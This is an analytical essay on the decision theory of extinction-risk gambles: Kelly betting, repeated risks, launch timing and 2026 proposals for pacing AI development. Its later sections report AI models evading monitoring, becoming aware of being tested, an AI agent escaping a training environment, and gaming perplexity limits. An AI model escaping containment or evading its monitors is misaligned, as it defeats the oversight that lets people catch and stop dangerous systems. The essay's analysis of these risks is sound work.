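Other theories judge a population partly by its average welfare. Suppose people today have an average welfare of 6 and future people would have 4. On a pure average view that counts only these two groups, extinction would be an improvement, because future people would lower the average. But the universe may also contain an enormous number of other beings, past or distant, with an average welfare of 2. Once they count, future people raise the average, and extinction becomes a loss. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that such a background population can change how large a loss an existential catastrophe is, and even whether it is a loss or a gain.

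Anyone who enters a number for extinction into a betting model therefore takes a side in this ethical dispute. Jones values extinction at zero and a present life at 6, which treats extinction as the sum of the individual deaths. That is a moral claim, and evidence about gamblers or growth rates cannot confirm it.

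## One gamble or many

The cutoffs so far mostly apply to a single gamble. A planner might accept a 5% chance of extinction for a large enough prize, but a civilization that took the same risk once a decade would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 140 years. A policy on extinction risk therefore needs an estimate of how many such risks are coming and whether taking one now would eliminate the others.

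### The arithmetic of survival

If the hazards in successive rounds are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance of surviving n rounds is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

The chance of surviving ten rounds is 35% if each carries a 10% risk of ruin, and 0.12% in Cowen's game. Any constant risk per round makes ruin certain eventually, and reducing it to a lower constant level only delays ruin.

The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if every hazard is below 100% and the hazards have a finite sum. It isn't enough for them to fall towards zero. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit, and the chance of surviving 100 rounds is 1 in 101. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to about 0.64, and the chance of survival never drops below 50%. The risks in Ord's illustrative budget also have a finite sum of 10%.

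A civilization is unlikely to last very long unless its hazard is very small. To have even a 10% chance of lasting another billion years, it would need an average hazard of about one in four million per century.

### Does repetition change what is rational?

*On extinction risk over time and AI* treats these products as a reason to refuse even the first gamble. Economists have studied a similar question about money since at least 1963. That year, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson described a bet he had offered over lunch, in which a colleague would win $200 for calling a coin toss correctly and lose $100 otherwise. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Over 100 tosses he could expect to win $5,000, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

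Samuelson called this a fallacy of large numbers. His proof works backwards from the last toss. If the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, he would want to skip the 100th toss however the first 99 had gone. He would therefore prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, he would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The proof depends on the condition about wealth, which is stricter than it looks. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, calculates that for someone who meets it, a dollar gained when they are already $2,000 richer adds at most 0.2% as much utility as a dollar near their present wealth. Few people value extra money so little. Samuelson himself warned that a long series might be worth accepting if single tosses became attractive at higher wealth and losses at lower wealth were not infinitely bad. Ross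 (1999), in *Adding Risks*, shows that accepting a series of good bets is "quite usual" for people who maximise expected utility.

For example, suppose each dollar below today's wealth counts 2.5 times as much as each dollar above it. One toss is worth half of 200 minus half of 250, or −25, so this person refuses. Two tosses have a one in four chance of winning $400, an even chance of winning $100, and a one in four chance of losing $200. They are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so the person accepts the pair. Someone who has already won the first toss would take a second, because even a loss would leave them ahead.

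By the same reasoning, someone who would accept another round at every level of wealth should accept any finite series of rounds. A person with linear value can therefore agree to ten rounds of Cowen's game knowing that the chance of ruin is 99.88%. Choosing the whole policy in advance would not change the decision, because ten rounds are worth 1.22 Earths on average and declining is worth one. If that seems mad, the problem is linear value, as Demski argued, rather than a failure to think ahead.

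When the number of rounds is unlimited, however, stopping after n rounds is worth 1.02ⁿ Earths on average, so stopping one round later is always better. A player who decides one round at a time will therefore never stop, which is the worst plan of all because it leaves nothing. The player can avoid this by committing in advance to a fixed number of rounds, say 20. But no number is the best one, and after 20 wins a 21st round will still be the better choice by the player's own values.

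Planners with a higher γ don't need such a promise. Suppose each round doubles everyone's consumption but carries a 3% chance of extinction, and nothing changes if the planner declines. The results below use Jones's assumption that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

| γ | Cutoff, first doubling | Cutoff, second | Cutoff, third | Rounds accepted at 3% | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
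| 0 | 14% | 22% | 31% | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 24 | 52% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 2 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1 | 3% |

The LessWrong essay predicts that people who accept one extinction risk will keep accepting more. This is right for γ = 0 and nearly right for γ = 1, but wrong for γ = 2 and γ = 3, because each success leaves less to gain from the next.

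### Rules that do depend on the number of rounds

Some people judge a gamble by whether it will probably leave them better off. They would accept a single round of Cowen's game, which has a 51% chance of success, but would not commit to two rounds, since both succeed only 26% of the time. For them, choosing a policy in advance would prevent disaster. Samuelson's colleague made the opposite choice, rejecting one bet but accepting many.

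Samuelson showed that this rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose X offers a slightly better than even chance of a small gain, and otherwise a large loss, while Z offers a slightly better than even chance of a small loss, and otherwise a large gain. The rule ranks X above doing nothing, and doing nothing above Z. But it also ranks Z above X, because Z turns out worse only when X yields its small gain and Z its small loss, which happens about a quarter of the time.

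Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which Pettigrew applied to extinction, gives the colleague a better defence. If he values money linearly but squares the probability of getting at least a given amount, one toss is worth −$25 to him. But any series of three or more tosses is worth taking, and 100 tosses are worth as much to him as a guaranteed $4,005.

Thoma asks what he should do if somebody offers him one toss a day for 100 days. If he is a "sophisticated" chooser, who predicts what he will want later and takes each decision afresh, he would refuse every day, although at the start he would have paid up to $4,005 to force himself to accept. If he is a "resolute" chooser, who picks the best overall plan and carries it out, he would accept every day.

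This creates a problem for Buchak's theory, because life is full of small risky choices, such as which train to catch or where to have lunch. Thoma argues that a resolute person who considers all of them together will treat each almost exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, so the caution that the theory was meant to explain largely disappears. But Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, concludes that theories which allow for risk aversion survive such arguments.

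Thoma's argument doesn't carry over to extinction, whoever is right about the lunch bet. Small gambles average out because someone who loses one can still take the next, but extinction rules out any further gambles. Repetition therefore makes the colleague's bets more attractive and Cowen's game less so. With squared probabilities and linear value, one round of Cowen's game is worth 2 × 0.51² = 0.52 Earths, two rounds are worth 0.27 and ten are worth 0.0015.

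This kind of caution offers only limited protection. If the chance of winning were 75% instead of 51%, each round would multiply the risk-weighted value by 2 × 0.75² = 1.125. The same cautious player would keep betting, even though the chance of surviving ten rounds would be only 6%.

### One risk that ends another

Taking one gamble can also shorten the series of gambles that civilization faces. Suppose civilization faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a new technology would remove that risk permanently but has a 10% chance of causing extinction at once. Without the technology, the chance of survival falls to 90% after about 105 years, so anyone who cares about survival beyond that date should take the gamble. Someone who wants to maximize the expected years of civilization up to a given date, rather than the chance of surviving to it, should take the gamble only if that date is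 more than about 215 years away.

If the 0.1% hazard lasts forever, humanity should eventually accept almost any one-time risk to escape it. But if the hazard would fall by 1% a year without the technology, the total future chance of extinction from it is only about 9.5%, so the gamble is never worth taking.

Binder's 2021 model asks when to take such a gamble if waiting makes it safer. Let p be the probability that a superintelligence launched today would be safe. Waiting a year raises p, but humanity may die of something else first. Binder's rule is to wait as long as p is growing by a larger percentage per year than the background hazard, and to launch when the two are equal. If δ is the background hazard and the risk of launching falls at a rate r, that happens when the launch risk has come down to

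δ / (δ + r).

| Background hazard per year | Launch risk falls 1% a year | Launch risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |

If launching carries a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, then under the rule one would wait about 29 years, which raises the overall chance of survival from 80% to 96%. Bostrom's planner, who counts individual deaths, would launch once the risk had fallen to about 19%. Most of that difference comes from the hazard each model uses. Bostrom's model sets the yearly death rate at one in 40, because it assumes that people have about 40 years left on average, and putting that figure into Binder's formula also gives about 19%.

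A government afraid of being destroyed by its rivals might likewise use its own hazard instead of humanity's. If that hazard were 1% a year, it would launch once the launch risk fell to 9%, while the rest of the world would want it to wait until the risk fell to 0.9%. Binder points out that a published safety technique that cut the launch risk from 12% to 8% could make extinction more likely, because this government might then launch instead of waiting.

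The rule compares launching now with waiting slightly longer, so it can miss a breakthrough that is decades away. It also assumes that a safe launch removes every later danger. If a safe launch removed only half of the background hazard, there would be less reason to hurry.

### Does growth shorten the dangerous period?

Economic growth might end the danger gradually, without any single launch. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) models an economy in which consumption creates existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. Under moderate assumptions, the risk rises and then falls, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Faster growth raises the risk in the short run but improves the chance of long-term survival. If risk grows too quickly with the size of the economy, and research yields too little, catastrophe is unavoidable.

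*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a simpler model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.2% yearly hazard before reaching complete safety. If that takes 100 years, its chance of surviving is 82%. If it moves twice as fast, the chance rises to 90%. If humanity stops halfway, the hazard continues until it kills everyone.

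They then add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. In their example, γ is 1.5 and the hazard is about 0.1% a year today. The hazard rises for about another 25 years before falling, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

In this model, survival is possible only if γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. When γ equals 1, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. That is too slow for survival because the total hazard grows without limit, as the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does. The condition on γ holds even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

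Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when all technologies speed up together. They also give an example in which only the dangerous technology speeds up. Suppose it grows roughly as t^0.9, while safety measures on a fixed schedule divide the risk by t². The hazard then falls as 1/t^1.1, just fast enough for survival to be possible. If the dangerous technology speeds up to t^1.1 and the safety measures do not, the hazard falls as 1/t^0.9 and catastrophe becomes certain. A race to build AI could easily have this effect, unless AI also speeds up safety work.

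Speed may also be irrelevant or harmful if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than living with it. In Jones's "Russian roulette" model of 2016, each advance carries its own risk however quickly it arrives, so going faster doesn't change the total risk, but stopping reduces it. If doubling the speed of research doubles the yearly hazard, the total risk stays the same because the research takes half as long. If the hazard quadruples, perhaps because hurried developers skip tests, the total risk doubles.

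### How safe the future has to become

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the hazard will fall as far as these hopes require. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts by assuming a constant risk of extinction per century. If that risk is 20%, the expected future is worth only four centuries of human life. Removing all of this century's risk would add just one more, because the later risks would remain.

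Many people who worry about extinction believe in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period that gives way to lasting safety. Thorstad replies that, on this view, the future is very valuable only if the period is short and the later risk is tiny. The table shows the benefit, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 |
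|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3.0 |

A person with a 20% daily risk of death should try hard to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and should focus on enjoying the time they have.

The later risk matters just as much for a gamble on AI. Suppose building superintelligence carries a one-time 10% risk, and humanity otherwise faces a 20% risk every century indefinitely. If success halves the later risk, the expected future grows from 4 centuries to about 8. If success cuts it to 0.1% a century, the expected future grows to about 900 centuries. The gamble is better than not building superintelligence in both cases, but only the second offers the immense future that people often cite in its favour.

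Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that growth will reduce the hazard enough. In Aschenbrenner's early model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the threats that worry people most, such as AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. And countries are likely to spend too little on safety, because each would rather let others pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model addresses the first objection by treating technology as the source of risk. They accept that their results could weaken or even reverse if governments respond badly, which is a serious concession given how little governments spend on these risks now.

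Other routes to safety have similar gaps. Colonies on Mars would help after an asteroid strike, but a hostile superintelligence or a deliberately spread disease could probably reach them. *The Precipice* puts natural risks at only about one in ten thousand this century, out of a total of one in six. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman's more hopeful view that the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries, thanks to cheap detection of diseases, better barriers and sterilisation, and local production that can recover from disruption. These measures could plausibly limit biological and natural disasters, but they offer little protection against a misaligned AI.

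*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) concludes that the arguments for such a period are too weak unless they appeal to AI. The AI argument is that a superintelligence could manage all other existential risks, perhaps by bringing civilization under the control of a single entity. *High risk, low reward* leaves this argument aside as too complicated for one paper.

### Is superintelligence one step or many?

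People who see superintelligence as one step think most of the danger lies in crossing a particular threshold. Nate Soares, who had just published a book on the subject, told Mounk on the podcast The Good Fight that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely result is that everybody dies. The commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* who expected success to bring lasting safety also sees a single step. If there is only one step, Binder's rule applies directly.

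AI may instead come as a series of ever stronger systems, each with its own risk. One participant in the forum discussion *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing* thought AI might help with climate change and nuclear war, but only after a few more generations of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. The participant said the benefits and risks would start to even out if each generation carried a one in ten thousand risk. Ten such generations would carry a total risk of 0.1%. At 1% each, 20 generations would carry a total risk of 18%, which a planner who approved each one separately might never notice.

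The total risk also depends on whether the risks are independent. Suppose developers' methods are equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 20% risk of killing everyone with each new system. The first system then carries a 10% risk, but humanity has a 55% chance of surviving ten systems, compared with 35% if each carried an independent 10% risk. If humanity survives all ten, the chance that the methods are unsafe falls from 50% to about 10%, and the risk from the next system falls to about 2%, even though nobody has made the methods safer.

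That reassurance holds only if the earlier systems could have caused extinction. If only systems above some threshold could do it, surviving any number of weaker ones shows almost nothing about the first one above it. Evaluations of what each system could do if it tried would help distinguish the two situations, as would the pattern of accidents. If failures grow steadily more serious as systems improve, the danger is probably spread over many steps, and there may be warnings before the worst one. A sudden jump in abilities without that pattern would suggest that one step carries most of the risk.

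Researchers could also check whether safety methods developed for one system still work on the next. If they do, and the risk starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90%. If every generation needs new methods and the risk stays at 5%, the chance of surviving 20 generations is 36%.

Whether to go faster depends on evidence about where the danger comes from. If existing systems would grow more dangerous even without new ones, for instance because more people learned to misuse them, a pause in development would leave that threat in place and better defences would be urgent. If nearly all the danger came from training and releasing stronger systems, a pause would prevent that danger until development resumed.

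Lasting safety also depends on what developers do after a success. A safe superintelligence would end the series of gambles only if it, or an agreement among governments, stopped everyone from building a more dangerous successor. If companies were already planning that successor, the first launch would be just one gamble in the series.

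## Whether the stake can be limited and the odds known

A developer who must either launch a superintelligence or hold it back can only stake everything or nothing. Under the Kelly rule, the developer should refuse to launch if there is any chance of losing everything. If failure would leave anything behind, the rule can allow a launch.

Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of doubling the world's wealth and otherwise leaves a fraction s of it. Its growth rate is

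0.9 ln 2 + 0.1 ln s,

which is above zero if s is more than 1/512, or about 0.2%. In Cowen's game, where the chance of losing is 49%, about 49% of the world would have to survive a loss. If the chance of losing were only 1%, less than one part in 10²⁹ would be enough.

If we count people instead of wealth, a growth-maximiser would refuse a 10% risk of killing everyone, whatever the prize, but would accept the same risk for a doubling if slightly more than 1/512 of humanity, about 16 million people, were sure to survive. The other eight billion would have the same 10% chance of dying in both cases. Having a reserve is therefore a poor reason to think a gamble acceptable, even though the Kelly rule depends on having one.

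### What would count as a partial stake

The closest equivalent to the money a Kelly gambler holds back is a group of people with their own food, energy and knowledge, living where the effects of a failed gamble cannot reach them. An isolated settlement might survive a pandemic, but it would be much less useful against a hostile superintelligence that could find it. Whether the settlement is a reserve or part of the stake therefore depends on the gamble.

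A reversible step also limits the loss. A city could let an AI system run its power grid for a month while engineers kept the manual controls working. If the system failed, the city would suffer blackouts and then return to manual control. The step is reversible only as long as the engineers keep their skills and the system cannot stop them from taking over.

Testing before a larger commitment makes people less likely to go ahead with a bet they would lose, which improves the odds of the bets they do make. It does not reduce how much a later failure would destroy.

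A government that drew lots and launched with a probability of one in ten would cut a 20% risk of extinction to 2%, but it would also cut the chance of success tenfold. For anyone who maximises expected utility, the lottery can never be better than the better of launching and refusing.

### One leap or two steps

A simple example shows how much a test can achieve. The numbers are invented, and the assumptions are:

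- A new AI design has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case a full launch kills everyone. Otherwise it is safe.
- Developers can first run a limited version. If the design is dangerous, even this has a 5% chance of killing everyone.
- A test of the limited version then flags 70% of dangerous designs, but also 10% of safe ones.
- Nobody ever launches a flagged design, and life continues as it is today.

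| Result | Single leap | Two steps with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Full gain | 80% | 72% |
| Life continues as today | 0% | 21.3% |
| Extinction | 20% | 6.7% |

The two steps cut the risk of extinction by two thirds, to 6.7%. One percentage point of that comes from the limited version itself and 5.7 from dangerous designs that pass. A design that passes still has about a 7% chance of being dangerous.

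This changes the decision of Jones's planner with a γ of 2, for whom extinction is worth 0, life today 6, and unlimited wealth 7. The leap is worth at most 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so the planner refuses it. The two steps are worth up to 0.72 × 7 + 0.213 × 6 = 6.3, so the planner accepts them if success would multiply consumption by more than about 2.3. But if the test flagged fewer than 42% of dangerous designs, this planner would refuse the two steps too, however large the gain in consumption.

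Someone who values outcomes linearly might still prefer to leap. If success is worth more than about 2.7 times the present world, the 8% chance of abandoning a safe design outweighs the reduction in risk from the test. This assumes that a flagged design is lost forever. If further study could clear every false alarm, the two steps would have the same 80% chance of success as the leap with a third of the risk, and their only disadvantage would be the delay.

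A strict Kelly bettor would refuse both plans, so the case for taking a civilizational gamble in stages has to come from a model in which extinction is a finite loss.

### Why gamblers stake less than the formula recommends

Professional gamblers and investors who use Kelly's formula often stake only part of what it recommends. When each bet is small compared with the bettor's wealth, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, and the growth rate at k times the Kelly stake is approximately

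k(2 − k) × the maximum growth rate.

| Multiple of the Kelly stake | Growth, compared with the maximum | Volatility, compared with full Kelly | Chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 150% | 79% |
| 2 | 0% | 200% | 100% |

Betting half the Kelly stake gives three quarters of the growth of the full stake with half the volatility, and it cuts the chance of losing half one's money by a factor of four. Betting one and a half times the Kelly stake gives the same growth as betting half of it, but with three times the volatility. At about twice the Kelly stake, growth falls to zero, and beyond that the bettor loses money in the long run.

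Bettors rarely double the stake on purpose, but a small mistake about the odds can have the same effect. If an even-money bet wins 55% of the time, the right stake is 10% of wealth. A gambler who thinks it wins 60% of the time stakes 20% and gets no growth. One who thinks it wins 50% of the time stakes nothing and also gets no growth. Larger underestimates do no further harm, but with larger overestimates the gambler loses money.

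Uncertainty by itself is not a reason to bet less. A Kelly gambler who thinks that the chance of winning is equally likely to be 50% or 70% should stake as if it were 60%. But gamblers choose the bets that look best out of many, and these are disproportionately the ones they have overrated. Suppose that the true advantages of a large set of even-money bets average zero, that errors in estimating them are as large as the real differences between the bets, and that both follow bell curves. The best guess at a bet's true advantage is then half the estimated advantage, so betting half Kelly on the estimate is the same as betting full Kelly on the corrected advantage.

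A Kelly bettor can also bet too much when the odds improve after the first bet, a problem known as Proebsting's paradox after the computer scientist Todd Proebsting. A gambler offered two to one on a fair coin places the Kelly stake, 25% of wealth. Before the toss, the bookmaker offers five to one on any further money. Winning would now leave the gambler with 1.5 times the starting wealth plus five times the new stake, and losing would leave 0.75 times the starting wealth minus the new stake. The Kelly-optimal addition is 22.5% of starting wealth, which brings the total stake to 47.5%. A gambler who saw only the five-to-one offer would stake 40%.

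If the odds on a fair coin rise smoothly from even money to b to one, and a gambler keeps adding the Kelly-optimal amount given the bets already placed, the total stake comes to 1 − 1/√b of the gambler's wealth. At a hundred to one, that is 90%, although the Kelly stake for a single offer stays below 50% at any odds. The gambler would have done better to wait for the final odds, but cannot take back the early bets.

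A civilization could get into a similar position by committing to a technology in stages while the technology's promise keeps growing. The comparison holds only if all the stages depend on the same unanswered question, such as whether a method for controlling AI works. A government that judged each stage separately could then end up risking far more than it would have accepted at the start.

### Odds that nobody can check

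Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction run from under 1% to over 90%. For a single gamble, a planner who maximises expected utility needs only an average of these, but that average depends almost entirely on how much weight the pessimists get. If the optimists say 1% and the pessimists 90%, the average is 9.9% when the pessimists get 10% of the weight and 18.8% when they get 20%. The planner in the worked example, who would accept a single leap to unlimited wealth at any risk below one in seven (14.3%), would accept at the first average and refuse at the second. No body of evidence shows which weight is right. The method of averaging also matters. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 46%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 23%.

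A gambler who keeps records can eventually discover that they have overestimated their edge. The difference between a 55% and a 60% chance of winning reaches twice the standard error after about 400 tosses. Nobody can keep such a record for extinction, and using near misses or the failures of weaker systems instead requires a theory of how small failures relate to fatal ones.

The advice to bet half as much also has no direct equivalent when the choice is yes or no. A planner could instead apply a safety margin to the estimated risk, and go ahead only if twice the estimate were below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 14.3%, the estimate would have to be below about 7.1%. Doubling gives some protection against underestimating the risk, the kind of error that ruins gamblers, but the factor of two is arbitrary and would be far too small a correction if the estimate were 1% and the true risk were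 50%.

Many of the people best placed to estimate the risk stand to gain more than others from success and lose about the same from extinction. With logarithmic utility and Jones's values, doubling one's consumption justifies a 10% risk of extinction, and a 55-fold gain justifies 40%. A founder who expects to become 55 times richer may therefore accept four times as much risk as someone who expects to become twice as rich, even if they agree about the odds. These incentives affect their estimates less predictably. Amodei's 25% was the highest of the three executives' estimates, and a frightening forecast can promote a product by making it seem powerful.

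Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to the idea that the odds are fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that it was "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation" to imagine AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold back a dangerous one, and that good choices could make it very small, though never zero.

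Amodei is right that a betting model with a fixed probability leaves out the most useful thing people can do, which is to improve the odds. But developers can overestimate their ability to do that, just as bettors can overestimate their edge. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei makes this mistake. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks it would probably also require an international agreement.

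### A wait before AI helps to build the next AI

Late in 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies proposed ways to move forward in stages. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman present their plans as Kelly bets, so it is fair to judge the plans by whether they would do what staging did in the example above.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. The November essay adds an outline for legislation. Its most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

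Anthropic has also begun to slow its development voluntarily. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

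Lifland has modelled how much time these measures would gain, with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait for every model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

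The value of a five-month wait depends on how fast safety research moves. If launching a superintelligence carries a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting five more months would reduce it to 19.1%. The same wait would reduce it to 15% if the risk halves every year, and to 7.7% if it falls by 90% a year. Amodei's wait begins after a model exists, which is when Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest, so the last figure is possible, but waiting doesn't guarantee that research will move that fast.

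Häggström compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thought Amodei's first essay suggested slowing to 50, but after the second he thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. He thinks the driver has to stop. The comparison is apt if nobody learns anything on the way, because slowing down then only delays the fall. It is less fair if the driver can use the extra time to find out where the edge is.

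A wait on its own only delays the gamble and does not create a reserve. The new model already exists during the wait, so it could already escape or someone could misuse it. Amodei's other proposals could change the size of the risk. He wants mandatory outside testing, independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and a government power to block the training or use of models that present an unacceptable risk. Together with the wait, these would make up the two-step plan, with a limited first stage, a test and somebody able to stop the second stage. Lifland supports the blocking power but expects decisions about when to use it to be contested, given the present state of risk assessment.

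Being able to stop a dangerous design matters as much as being able to test for one. In the worked example, if there were an even chance that a flagged design went ahead anyway, the risk of extinction would be about 13% instead of 6.7%. The risk would be the same whether the same company ignored the result or a rival launched something equally dangerous.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

Altman and Brockman propose limits on capability instead of a fixed wait. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, they write that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities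 grow, and that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

This is closer to a partial stake than a waiting period is. If people can still watch a system and switch it off, deploying it is a reversible step, and a civilization that stays below the limit keeps the ability to recover. Altman and Brockman also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, so the series of steps could end with a decision not to build it. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

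The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In Kelly's terms, a gambler could bet on each next fragment of a text at fixed odds, dividing all the money in proportion to the model's predictions. Any fall in the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss, would raise the growth rate of the gambler's money by exactly the same amount. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts, but not how much depends on its behaviour.

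OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure about a week earlier. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him asking developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He also expects that, as models improve, the main ways of auditing them will get worse and models will become more aware of being tested. In the worked example, the chance of catching a dangerous design would then fall just as the steps became more dangerous. He is therefore right to require a better monitoring method before the next step.

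Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but sees three drawbacks in using perplexity as the yardstick. The first is that perplexity takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which rewards teach a model to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but scored 137 on an overall measure of capability while o3 scored 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

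Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

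His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI behave in unintended ways. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. If so, the limit could make each step smaller but more dangerous. Kaplan would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

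Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much it misses for models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

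The effect of loosening a limit matters as much as the limit itself. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the cap without using them all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic has the same concern. Once the cap rose, a company could apply the unused methods all at once and quickly return to near the old trend. If the cap had halved progress for two years, about a year's worth of progress could arrive in a single jump rather than in several small steps with a test after each.

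Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worthwhile, because the time gained is useful and governments could loosen the limit gradually or keep it. They would prefer to restrict the hidden progress as well. Raising the limit in small increments, and testing again after each, would preserve most of the benefit of staging. Refusing an increment when a test fails may be harder, since every company would by then have better methods ready to use. OpenAI says its own pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its much milder delays.
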